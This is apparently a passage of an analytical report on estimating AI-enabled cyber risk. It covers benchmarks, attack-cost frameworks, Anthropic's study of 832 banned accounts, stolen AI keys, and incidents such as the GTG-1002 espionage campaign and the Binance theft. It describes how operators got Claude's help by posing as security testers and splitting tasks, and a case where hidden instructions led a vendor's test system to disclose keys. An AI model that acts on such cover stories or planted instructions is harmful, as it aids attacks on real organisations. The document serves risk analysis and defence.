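All of this is about the AI of 2025. To represent AI capability at the time, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55% on a selection of Cybench tasks and a score of 12.5% on BountyBench by a system built on OpenAI's o3. In May 2024, GPT-4o had solved only 12.5% of Cybench. Murray and colleagues suspected that their BountyBench figure was already too low, because nobody had published results for newer models.

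As of late 2026, models have largely solved many of the benchmarks that were difficult in 2025, so the estimates for an AI system that can solve every task in the two benchmarks are probably a better guide to the present than those labelled as current. They are also higher. In the ransomware scenario, the language models' estimate of the most likely yearly damage rises from about $103 million to $196 million.

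A benchmark also stops being useful for estimating risk once a model gets everything right, because even a much better model can't score any higher and the risk estimate stays the same. The analysts then have to choose a harder test and ask the experts again.

### Looking for the expensive steps

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, published in March 2025, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that the main danger of advanced AI in cyberattacks is that it could simplify stages that used to need a lot of time or rare skills. They selected seven typical kinds of attack based on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, then looked for the stages that take attackers a lot of time or skill.

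They define a bottleneck as any phase that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources, whether or not attackers often fail at it. To check their list of bottlenecks, they asked ten security experts at Google about thirteen major attacks since 2010. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical colleague would need to repeat each phase without AI.

Preparing the malicious software and other tools took 36% of the resources on average and was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks. Researching the target took 19% and was a bottleneck in seven. Averages in dollars were less stable. The final phase, in which attackers carry out their goal, cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 without the 2020 SolarWinds attack.

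The 10% limit is justified because AI can't save more on a phase than that phase's share of the attack's total cost. If a phase takes a share s of the total and AI reduces the cost of that phase by a fraction r, the total falls by s × r. Halving the cost of a phase that takes 36% of the total saves 18%. If a phase takes 5%, the saving is at most 5%, even if AI eliminates that cost entirely.

But an attack can still fail at a step that takes little time or money. In the ransomware scenario, the gang can easily demand a ransom, yet only about 30% of victims pay. Someone who estimated only the time and money each step takes would overlook this one, but estimating each step's chance of success would reveal it. The opposite is true of work that takes months but nearly always succeeds.

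The results also depend on the assumed wage. Rodriguez and colleagues converted days of work into money at $500,000 a year, whereas the SaferAI team assumed about $30,000 for a Russian specialist. At the lower wage, equipment and infrastructure would make up a larger share of the total cost, and different phases might count as bottlenecks. A gang without anyone as skilled as a Google employee might also get stuck at a step that the experts considered quick.

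Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because they apply to more kinds of misuse, and because estimating a cost requires converting time, money and knowledge into one unit. They accept that cost may be a simpler way to think about uplift. The two measures also affect each other. For example, if an attack becomes cheaper, a gang can afford more attempts, which raises A in the formula even if p stays the same.

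Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 tasks related to the bottlenecks. It solved 11, but that result is now outdated. Their criticism of the tests of the time may have stayed relevant for longer. They wrote that evaluators paid a lot of attention to whether AI could exploit software flaws, and much less to whether it could research a target or help an intruder stay hidden.

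### False precision

The figure of $102 million a year is a product of estimates, several of which are little more than educated guesses. Readers wouldn't mistake the sentence "a gang could attack small companies" for a forecast, but they could mistake a dollar amount for a measurement. The amount is easier to quote without its assumptions, and readers may reasonably assume from its precision that $50 million and $300 million have been ruled out.

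With the AI of 2025, the language models' estimates for the ransomware scenario ranged from about $9 million to $1.7 billion, excluding the most extreme 5% at each end. The top of that range is about 200 times the bottom, so the increase from $103 million to $196 million is small by comparison.

Murray and colleagues concede much of this. They call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They reply that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, so they can improve the estimates together.

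When the experts estimated how many new ransomware gangs AI would add, some doubted that it would add many, because the hardest part of entering the business isn't technical. A newcomer has to be accepted by an established criminal organisation, one of which had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could do without such an organisation by using old, publicly available ransomware code. The sceptics answered that a gang needs a reputation that victims take seriously. If the experts had been asked whether AI "significantly" increases the risk, they might all have said yes. Estimating the number of gangs showed them that they disagreed about the value of a criminal's reputation, which someone could investigate.

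Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears in the yearly figures, something is wrong with the model. A predicted increase of 1.5 times would be much harder to check, because yearly figures can vary by more than that. In one survey they use, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million to $1 million in a single year. The scenarios also leave out how defenders respond to AI, so a missing increase could mean that the estimate was wrong or that companies had protected themselves better.

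The reply is more convincing for the individual estimates than for the total. One expert might expect 100 gangs with 10 attempts each, and another 20 gangs with 50 attempts each. Their totals would be the same, and only the separate estimates would show that they disagree about how many gangs there are and how often each one attacks. "Somewhere between ten million and two billion dollars" would describe the total more fairly than $102 million.

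### Choosing between measures

A scenario without numbers can show that two protective measures would both help, but not which one to pay for first. Suppose an industry association wants to protect its members from the gangs that use AI to do $3.24 million of damage a year. Better backups would halve the harm per attack and save $1.62 million a year. Fixing software flaws faster would lower an attack's chance of success from 3% to 2% and save $1.08 million a year. If the backups cost $800,000 a year and the faster fixes $200,000, the backups save about $2 per dollar spent and the fixes more than $5. The association should start with the fixes, even though the backups prevent more damage.

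By the same numbers, perfect safeguards against misuse by the AI system's provider would bring the damage back to the baseline of $1 million, but no lower, since the gangs were attacking companies before they had AI. Backups and repairs also reduce the baseline damage. SaferAI's estimates assume that attackers have full access to the AI system, so they don't measure how well existing safeguards work.

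Some errors don't affect the ranking. If there are 12 gangs instead of 120, both savings shrink to a tenth and the repairs still come first. But the repairs would then save $108,000 and cost $200,000, so neither measure would be worth its price. This supports Murray and colleagues' advice to use the results only for comparisons, although an association setting a budget also needs the absolute amounts.

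Other errors do change the ranking. If faster repairs lower the chance of success only from 3% to 2.8%, they save about $1.10 per dollar spent and fall behind the backups. The association should therefore check this estimate before it checks the number of gangs, by first trying the repairs at a few member companies.

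## What misuse of deployed systems shows

Companies that run AI systems keep records of what people ask those systems to do, so they can see some of what experts otherwise have to guess. When they investigate an attacker, they can check which steps of the attack that person wanted help with. With a large collection of such cases, experts can correct scenarios that misrepresent AI's role in an attack.

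*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to use a different source, news reports. It examined about 200 cases of misuse reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Most needed little technical skill. People used widely available tools, often to imitate someone's face or voice, and seldom attacked the AI systems themselves. These findings are a useful correction to scenarios such as hijacked drone swarms. But journalists mostly learn of misuse that somebody notices, so they are more likely to report a fake video of a politician than a criminal's use of a chatbot to repair malware, which the criminal would try to hide.

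### 832 banned accounts

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues at Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. Anthropic banned other accounts in the same period, but the analysis includes only those with enough detail to tell which techniques the user had worked on.

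They summarised what each user had done, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations, about 17 per account, covering all 14 tactics then in the catalogue and 482 techniques. Each observation means that somebody used the AI for a technique, possibly just to write a script, so the total is not a count of attacks.

| What people used the AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
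|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing tools, nearly always malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Switching off or weakening defences | 54.9% |
| Moving through a network already entered | 6.5% |

(The rows overlap. Disguising code, for example, is one way of evading defences.)

Most of these people wanted help with preparation, which fits Rodriguez and colleagues' estimate that preparing malware and other tools took more than a third of an attack's resources. The top row also supports their complaint that evaluators paid too little attention to whether AI can help an intruder stay hidden.

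SaferAI's estimates match Anthropic's data less closely. In those estimates, privilege escalation, lateral movement and impact were among the five tactics that most influenced how AI changed an attack's chance of success. The three together make up only about 6% of the observations in Anthropic's data.

The estimates could still be right, because how often people ask for help with a step is a poor guide to how much the help matters. An attacker may need dozens of attempts to get a piece of malware working, but only one good suggestion to reach the server with the customer data. Many attackers also never get far enough to ask. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used AI to move through a network, but if only 100 of the account holders ever got into one, more than half of those who could have used this help did. The share should be calculated from the number of successful break-ins, which a provider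 rarely knows.

### A score that adds

Guru and colleagues also scored each account from 0 to 100 for how much concern its use of AI deserves. The score is the sum of three components: the threat the user poses, the model's contribution to the harm the user asked for, and the observed or possible impact. The classical formula for cyber risk instead multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact.

Multiplication makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed. If one necessary ingredient is missing, the attack fails, and the product is zero. An investigator who has to decide which cases to look at first has a different problem. Suppose she rates each component from 0 to 10 (the ratings are invented):

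| | User | AI's contribution | Impact | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes working malware, no known victim | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Clumsy fraudster with one known victim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 9 |

Multiplying the scores ranks the malware author last because one of them is zero. This is a problem because the zero only means that nobody has found a victim yet. AI providers are normally in this position, since they can read the request for malware but usually can't see the computer where the malware ends up.

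She could keep the multiplication and replace the zero with the average impact of similar cases. That would solve the problem of the missing victim, but not a second problem Guru and colleagues describe. An inexperienced user playing with a coding agent may accidentally produce an attack program that spreads by itself. The user's intent really is zero here, but the company would still want to know what its model had done.

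Adding up the values has two drawbacks. As Guru and colleagues say, the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed, so nobody can use them for the kind of expected-damage calculation that SaferAI does. A high value can also make up for a low one, as in the British ranking of AI-enabled crimes, but that matters less when the score is used only to choose whom to investigate first.

### Skill, risk and a changing sample

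The 54 accounts that used AI to move through a network (lateral movement) had the highest average risk score, 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. No other technique predicted a high score as well. This is partly due to the scoring method, since Guru and colleagues say it gives lateral movement one of the highest risk weights per actor.

Guru and colleagues avoided this circularity when they looked at technical skill by removing it from the score and comparing it with the remainder. The correlation was weak (r = 0.28), so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score, if the relationship is linear. The number of techniques an account used was about as weakly correlated with the full score (r = 0.27). The median account used 16 techniques, which they say might have suggested a mature, well-funded operation five years earlier.

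A developer who uses skill to decide which attackers to worry about would therefore misjudge many of these users. Zhang's profiles of threat actors begin with technical sophistication, but a team that fills them in should probably not dismiss an actor just because it rates low on that measure.

The weak correlation is limited evidence for two reasons. The score measures AI's part in the misuse, so an expert who needs little help may get a modest score and still do enormous damage. The sample also leaves out most of the range. Height is a poor guide to who scores the most points in a professional basketball league, because short players rarely get into the league. Similarly, everyone in Anthropic's sample had done enough to be banned and had left a detailed trail, and weaker users may have done neither.

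The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

Some of the increase in risk is probably real. Better detection could explain all of it only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times as good at catching and documenting the riskier accounts, relative to the others. That is a lot for half a year, though not impossible for a company that was improving its detection of these people. The kind of help that people wanted also changed. Observations of developing tools fell by 12% and of phishing by 8.6%, while observations of listing the accounts on a system, which usually means that the attacker is already inside, rose by 8.9%.

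Guru and colleagues also say that more people are using AI for cyberattacks. This may well be true, but a rising share of risky accounts in a selected sample can't establish it, because the share would also rise if the number of risky accounts stayed the same and some of the amateurs gave up.

### The missing entry

All 13,873 observations could be mapped to ATT&CK, but Guru and colleagues conclude that the catalogue has no entry for AI agents that link the stages of an attack, choose the next move based on what they have just found, and carry it out without waiting for a person. They conclude that using agents this way sets the most dangerous users apart.

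Their example is a spying operation that Anthropic made public in November 2025. It got the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more.

The perfect fit came from the procedure, because searching a summary for catalogued techniques can only turn up catalogued techniques. The procedure also discards information about how the techniques were connected, which counting them afterwards can't recover.

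An attack tree also doesn't show how fast the attacker works. In the online shop's tree, the branches for the stolen staff login look the same whether a person or an agent does the work. Suppose the break-in takes ten steps. A person who needs half an hour for each step will take five hours, so an employee who reads the security alerts once an hour has a good chance of stopping it. An agent that needs one minute per step will finish in ten minutes, so the employee will usually see the alerts only after the break-in is over.

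The fixed list also left out a place where the provider might intervene. The spies had connected ordinary security-testing tools to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, so that the agent could run them itself. A team working through ATT&CK would have found entries for malware, stolen passwords and remote logins, but none that led them to examine that connection.

MITRE has since narrowed the gap by adding AI-related techniques to ATT&CK. Its sister catalogue, ATLAS, also has an entry for deploying an AI agent. Such an entry records that the attacker had an agent, but not how much of the attack the agent ran or whether anyone approved its decisions. Guru and colleagues would like new categories that span multiple techniques, and Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE.

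### Stolen AI access

Google Threat Intelligence Group, Google's team of threat analysts, draws on more kinds of evidence than Anthropic's study does. It uses misuse of Google's own model, Gemini, its tracking of known groups, and the work of Mandiant, a Google company that helps victims of break-ins. Its reports therefore cover people who attack AI systems as well as people who use them to attack something else.

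Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported that attackers had made no breakthrough against the core security of leading models and were instead targeting the components around them, such as the software libraries that connect a model to a company's other systems, or the add-on "skills" that people install to give an agent new abilities. In March, a criminal group had claimed responsibility for tampering with several widely used software packages, including LiteLLM, which passes a company's requests to different AI models and so handles the access keys for all of them.

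Those keys are valuable because whoever holds one can run an expensive model at somebody else's expense, which security people call LLMjacking. Attackers usually get in with a stolen login or key for the victim's cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), which covers a separate Google report from November. Some attackers collect keys that programmers left in public code. One group tested them with requests too small to set off the victims' alarms.

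Some criminals break in, and others run services that resell the access. One such service charges about $60 a month for a plan that would cost between $100 and $250 from a legitimate seller. A thief who supplied the service with access made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly a million dollars.

None of the German white paper's seven scenarios involves someone stealing the AI and renting it out. There was little market for this at the time, but it is now common enough that dedicated shops rent out stolen AI at listed prices, and a team that copied those scenarios today would miss it.

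In several of the incidents, the victim's AI services were switched off until the thieves turned them on. A company that doesn't use AI would be unlikely to list these services among its assets, but leaving them out of a threat analysis of its cloud account would be a mistake. The European standard's warning about superfluous functions also applies to an entire AI service that the company doesn't use.

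Attackers also get in through the programs people use to work with AI. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that suspected North Korean hackers attacking cryptocurrency platforms changed a settings file so that starting Claude Code also downloaded a back door. Other criminals only want to read such files because they may contain keys in plain text, according to SecurityBrief US.

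### Accounts are not people

The trade in stolen access also complicates Anthropic's study, which treats every account as one actor. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes tools that pool many accounts behind a single address, which could hide each user's pattern of requests from the provider. The security company CrowdStrike reports a hijacked account that sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, many of them apparently from a reseller's customers (Shivam, *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*).

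The data treat each account as one attacker. If ten small-time criminals share an account and each tries two techniques that the others don't, they appear as one versatile attacker with 20 techniques, while a gang that spreads its work over ten accounts looks like ten beginners. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many of the 832 accounts were shared or split in this way, but both the median of 16 techniques per actor and the weak link between the number of techniques and the risk depend on it.

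### Recorded attacks on machine learning

In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) collected 93 threats to AI systems from public sources and looked for the techniques, common entry points and stages of a system's life that they involve. They report that attackers most often target testing, inference (when a finished model answers requests), training and data collection.

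Inference is a natural place to start because an attacker with no inside knowledge can question a model through its public interface, as any customer can. With enough answers, the attacker can train a copy of the model or find out whether particular data was used to train it. Attacking during training is harder because the attacker must first get false examples into the data.

But only 38 of the 93 threats come from databases of incidents. The other 55 come from research papers, which often describe threats that the researchers themselves made work in a laboratory. Of the 38, 26 come from ATLAS, which includes demonstrations by security researchers. Poisoned training data is also a better subject for a paper than a stolen password, so the ranking of stages may reflect what academics like to study at least as much as what criminals do.

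Foundjem and colleagues used a language model to extract the techniques from more than 300 articles, and some details need checking. They write in their summary that the threats affect pretraining and inference most, which doesn't quite match the list of four stages. They also give the language model GPT-2 as an example of a convolutional neural network, a design best known for recognising images.

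Their search through 854 machine learning projects on public code sites is closer to ordinary security work. The most common weaknesses were openings for denial of service, input that the software fails to check properly, and buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than fits. All three are much older than today's AI. Google's incident responders report a similar pattern in actual attacks. According to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*, stolen logins and systems without the latest updates are still the classic entry points, and AI has mainly changed the speed of attacks.

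This is a good reason for a team with little time to check passwords and updates before looking for poisoned data, but not to drop the unusual scenarios altogether. Attackers have little need for unusual attacks while ordinary ones still work.

### How fast the picture changes

Marchal, Xu and colleagues found that misuse takes little skill, and in one sense that still holds. Guru and colleagues describe people of low and medium skill who now use AI in live operations. What the person does may be as simple as it was in 2024, but the AI now does more. In Anthropic's study, 80% of the accounts used the company's coding agent.

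Google's reports describe the same development. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described a new phase in which malware uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. By early September 2026, the group's analysts had seen AI agents handle several connected tasks, including in one campaign that collected thousands of logins in under six hours. They had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack on a real target, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

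Ten weeks later, Google's analysts reported a system that worked without a human directing it. It compared web applications before and after a security update to work out which flaw the update had fixed, then wrote an attack and launched it against sites that had not installed the update. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the analysts found the system because its operator had left the server open to the internet.

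The date of a "first" in such a report is when somebody was caught, and a more careful operator might have run something similar in the spring without anyone noticing. The jump between September and November may therefore be partly luck, but it is still a reason to be wary of old data. The last of Anthropic's 832 accounts dates from March 2026, so an analyst who uses that study to judge how much of an attack an agent can manage alone will be several generations of models behind.

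### Cases that nobody counts

Every such collection contains only the misuse that somebody detected, and some attackers are easier to detect than others. Suppose there are 800 careless attackers and 200 careful ones. If a provider catches half of the careless attackers and a tenth of the careful ones, its records will contain 400 careless attackers and 20 careful ones. Careful attackers would then be a fifth of all attackers but less than 5% of those recorded. Google's analysts say that attacks with the current agent tools are noisy and leave recognisable traces, so noisy attacks are probably overrepresented among those they know about.

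Selecting only cases with enough detail can bias the sample in the other direction. Investigators presumably spend more time on serious cases, so those cases have the fullest files. Anthropic's selection could therefore make its average banned user look more dangerous than they are, while its most dangerous users remain undetected. The two errors don't reliably cancel out, and nobody knows how large they are.

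Decoys can record misuse without relying on a victim or provider to notice it. Researchers at Pillar Security set up fake AI systems that looked as if someone had left them unprotected. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. Attempts began within hours of a system appearing in search engines for connected devices. Real systems with the same mistakes presumably attract the same attackers. However, the number of sessions doesn't show how many attackers there were, because one automated scanner can produce thousands of sessions. A decoy without a password also reveals nothing about people who go after well-protected systems.

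The companies also report on their own products, or on dangers that they sell protection against. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) points out that attackers use Google's model while Google tries to stop them. In its November report, Google recommends that defenders use AI agents too, and mentions its newest model as a help. Anthropic has reasons to look vigilant and to avoid looking like the attackers' preferred supplier. To its credit, it published the unflattering 80% figure for its own coding agent.

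This interest is more likely to lead to selective use of true numbers than to false ones. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that have no fix yet) in August 2026, nearly three times the 2025 monthly average of 8. IT-Administrator adds that the monthly average for 2026 was 11. If that average covers January to August, the other seven months averaged about 9.4, only slightly more than in 2025. August may have been the start of a trend or just a bad month, and the count doesn't separate exploits made with AI from the rest.

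Reports of misuse sometimes omit the most useful number. Matthews (2026) notes in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations the automated system had successfully attacked. Without that number, an analyst can include such a system in a scenario but can't say how often the attack works, which is the p in SaferAI's formula.

Some misuse would stay invisible even if every provider published everything. People can run open-weight models on their own computers, where no provider sees the requests, and the system that Google found was connected to local models as well as commercial ones. Threat reports would also leave out the white paper's overbearing employer, whose account is in good standing. Evidence about him would have to come from works councils, data protection authorities and labour courts, which don't use ATT&CK's categories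 in their files.

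## Single incidents compared with earlier scenarios

Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare, step by step, with the scenarios that experts wrote between 2018 and 2022. For three of the incidents, the main account comes from the AI company whose model the attackers used. For the fourth, it comes from the victim. The intruder and the victim give different accounts of the fifth.

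### A spying campaign that AI mostly ran

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using its AI, Claude, to break into organisations and spy on them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

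People chose the targets and approved the riskier steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. The AI did most of the rest. In one example, it worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving it permission to continue.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of activity. At the peak, the group sent several requests per second, too fast for a person to have typed each one. The request rate is weaker evidence for a percentage, because choosing a target may take a minute and still matter more than a thousand routine requests.

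The operators exploited the model's tendency to accept users' claims about themselves by saying they worked for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also split the work into tasks that looked harmless individually. An administrator might routinely check whether a password works, for example, but would not normally do so at one unrelated organisation after another. The important safeguard was therefore to examine a user's requests together. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and Anthropic banned the accounts over the next ten days, but by then the group had broken into several organisations.

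The AI also hindered the group by reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so they had to check its results. These errors don't seem to have deterred other attackers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), this way of working had spread within a year to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to people working alone.

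### Three weeks on a stolen key

The September 2026 report also describes GTG-50014, a group of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters. ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. The group usually broke into victims' systems with stolen login details. During several break-ins, it also took the victims' AI keys, the codes that identify a company's software to an AI provider. It used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and broke into a French retail chain.

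Anthropic notes that a criminal can resell a stolen key, use it for free computing, or use it to hide their identity. The last use is probably the hardest for a provider to deal with, because the criminal looks like a familiar customer and blocking the key may also shut down that customer's legitimate software.

The customer is better placed to notice the theft because it knows what its own software should be doing. But a company that only looks at its monthly bill could easily miss three weeks of theft. A daily spending limit would help against thieves who use a stolen key heavily. It would help less against a political hacker in the same report, who ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys and blended his requests in with the owners'. Anthropic advises companies to guard AI keys as carefully as the credentials for their most important systems.

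### A surveillance system that outlived the ban

In Mali, one subscriber used Claude in place of a team of programmers to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports Anthropic's assessment that he was a consultant working with the country's state intelligence service. The platform monitored about 25 million SIM cards across Mali's three mobile networks. It also bypassed a law requiring operators to get a court order before disclosing certain records.

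Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system ran on AI models installed on its owners' computers, so the ban did not affect it. In a case like this, a provider can intervene only while the customer is still building the system.

After that, the court order is the more important safeguard. A programmer can easily leave out a rule that exists only on paper. The rule would be harder to get round if the phone companies' own systems released records only after a court had confirmed the order, though a government that controls the courts or the phone companies could still get the records.

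### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking group. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that the sister of North Korea's leader called the accusation a "grave political provocation", and that Binance had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the money.

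Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) retells the attack from Binance's own incident report:

1. In June, an engineer who was looking for an AI coding tool installed a tampered program. Binance's security team noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned his role and the names of his colleagues.
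2. In September, the attackers invited a second engineer to job interviews at a company that didn't exist. They persuaded him to download an infected "assignment" onto his work computer.
3. On 20 October, they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' computers. One belonged to the engineer from June.
4. On 29 October, they used a permission they had found on his computer to run a program inside Binance, and through it reached the service that signs transfers.

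In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks that only the victim's AI tool was new: "The new thing here is not that the attacker had AI ..." The tampered program, fake recruiter, stolen credentials and overly broad permission were all classic methods that didn't require a model.

Segal called the Binance incident the first large one to publicly raise the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI. An intruder had already used another company's AI tool in a case that involved far less money, which Anthropic described at least seven weeks before Segal's interview. A Russian-speaking criminal hid instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated test system processed, and the system disclosed the keys it held.

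Help Net Security's account leaves open whether the attackers tricked Binance's AI tool or simply used permissions it already had. If they tricked it, Binance would need a tool that is better at recognising malicious instructions. If the tool could reach other engineers' computers at any employee's request, removing that access would help more. Binance has since rebuilt both its internal AI tools and its access controls, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026), which would cover either possibility.

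Segal's company sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial interest in fake interviews, but his main advice doesn't require his product. He says that nobody should run a stranger's code on a work computer, and that a disposable virtual machine (a simulated computer that can be deleted after use) is free and would defeat this kind of attack. He also points out that an employee who becomes suspicious after such an interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to a job search. Companies should therefore promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports it. He doesn't know whether this reluctance to report played any part at Binance.

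Goncalo Magalhaes of the security firm Immunefi noted in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) that no secret keys had leaked, because Binance's own systems signed the withdrawals. A withdrawal cap that the signing service couldn't lift would probably have reduced the loss, and might have helped regardless of how the attackers got in.

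Binance had an interest in describing the attack as sophisticated. It wrote that "0-day malware" had got past its protection software, borrowing the term from zero-day exploits. The analyst Will Dormann replied that there is no such thing as 0-day malware, and that two employees had run malware which the software failed to recognise. Changpeng Zhao, a co-founder of Binance, wrote that a theft of this size meant "serious security failures".

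### Into Anthropic through its suppliers

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral reported that it had entered Anthropic's internal systems as part of a programme in which Anthropic pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Cathedral's researchers first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. They then turned to the sales and administration software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and Cathedral's AI agents found a way in within 12 hours.

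Cathedral and Anthropic agree on the entry point but not on how serious the intrusion was. According to Inc. Russia, citing an article in The Washington Post, Cathedral says its agents found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic confirms access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners. It says nobody reached customers' conversations, its code or its models. Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral responds that it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

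Cathedral and Anthropic each benefit from their own version of events. Cathedral sells AI-based security to companies and the US government, and Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) says a frightening report is its best advertising. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, security chief at another AI company, reviewed the findings for The Washington Post. He thought Cathedral had found something big and Anthropic could have done much better.

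Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. Anthropic's and Cathedral's accounts can both be true. Infobae objects that 12 hours were still enough to read salaries and transcripts, so detecting the intruder did not prevent the harm. Limiting in advance what the suppliers' programs could access would have helped more against an agent that works this fast.

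Infobae describes this incident as part of a pattern. In July, three researchers had entered OpenAI's systems through its public developer forum and reached its internal code, after spending less than $3,000 on AI. An AI company may guard its models closely while its sales staff use the same software as companies in other industries.

### What the experts foresaw

The earlier scenarios closest to the five incidents come from the Oxford workshop's report by Brundage and colleagues (2018), the British ranking of crimes by Caldwell and colleagues (2020), and the German white paper (2022). The United Nations' three stories about terrorists (2021) do not closely resemble any of the incidents.

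| What happened | Closest earlier scenario | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A state monitors SIM cards on all of a country's mobile networks (Mali) | States automate surveillance to suppress dissent (2018) | Foreseen |
| AI agents find flaws in business software (Anthropic) | AI speeds up the search for software flaws (2018) | Foreseen |
| A tailored lure infects an employee's computer, which leads to the money (Binance) | A brochure about model trains leads to control of a security robot (2018) | Foreseen |
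| AI does most of the work in about 30 attempted break-ins (GTG-1002) | More automated hacking (2018), attacks on many systems at once (2020) | Partly foreseen |
| Thieves use a company's own AI tool against it (Binance) | Hackers turn a stadium's drones on the crowd (2022) | Partly foreseen |
| One consultant has AI write a surveillance system (Mali) | AI gives unskilled people the abilities of skilled attackers (2018) | Partly foreseen |
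| Spies win an AI's help with a cover story (GTG-1002) | Attackers tamper with the data an AI learns from (2018) | Missed |
| Criminals work for three weeks on a stolen AI key (GTG-50014) | Attackers copy a model by questioning it (2018) | Missed |

GTG-1002 is the hardest case to judge. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to choose targets, evade detection and respond to what the target does, alone or together with people. Participants in the British workshop discussed attacks that probe many systems in parallel, which fits a campaign against 30 organisations rather well, but they were unsure whether anyone could carry out such attacks. Neither group described a general-purpose assistant that anyone can rent and that will do the work if the customer lies to it. The campaign also came more than seven years after Brundage and colleagues' report, which looked only five years ahead.

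Stolen AI access is a clearer miss. The experts considered theft from AI companies, but they pictured someone copying the model, whereas a criminal with a stolen key wants to use the original for a few weeks while somebody else pays. Copying has since become a serious problem too. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes Anthropic's accusation that seven laboratories based in China questioned Claude on a huge scale to train their own models, in one case with nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

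The white paper predicted forged messages in a manager's style, and its remedy was to write to the manager's usual address. The Binance case shows how a small change to such a scenario can defeat that remedy. The engineer at Binance spoke to a man who claimed to be the chief executive of a company that didn't exist, so if the engineer had written to that executive's usual address, the attackers would have answered.

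A scenario can also suggest the right defence against an incident that is very different from it. The white paper's scenario about falling drones has little in common with the Binance theft, but its rule for the drones works even if the operations centre is compromised. A cap on withdrawals that a compromised signing service can't lift applies the same idea. The story about model trains is much more like the theft but is less help in finding this defence.

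### Why a match is weak evidence

Foreseeing these incidents is less impressive than it sounds, because an expert who predicts that people will keep doing what they already do, with better tools, will usually be right. Criminals were sending tailored lures, and states were watching dissidents, long before 2018. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, says in The Next Web that AI makes state surveillance cheaper but doesn't change whom governments target.

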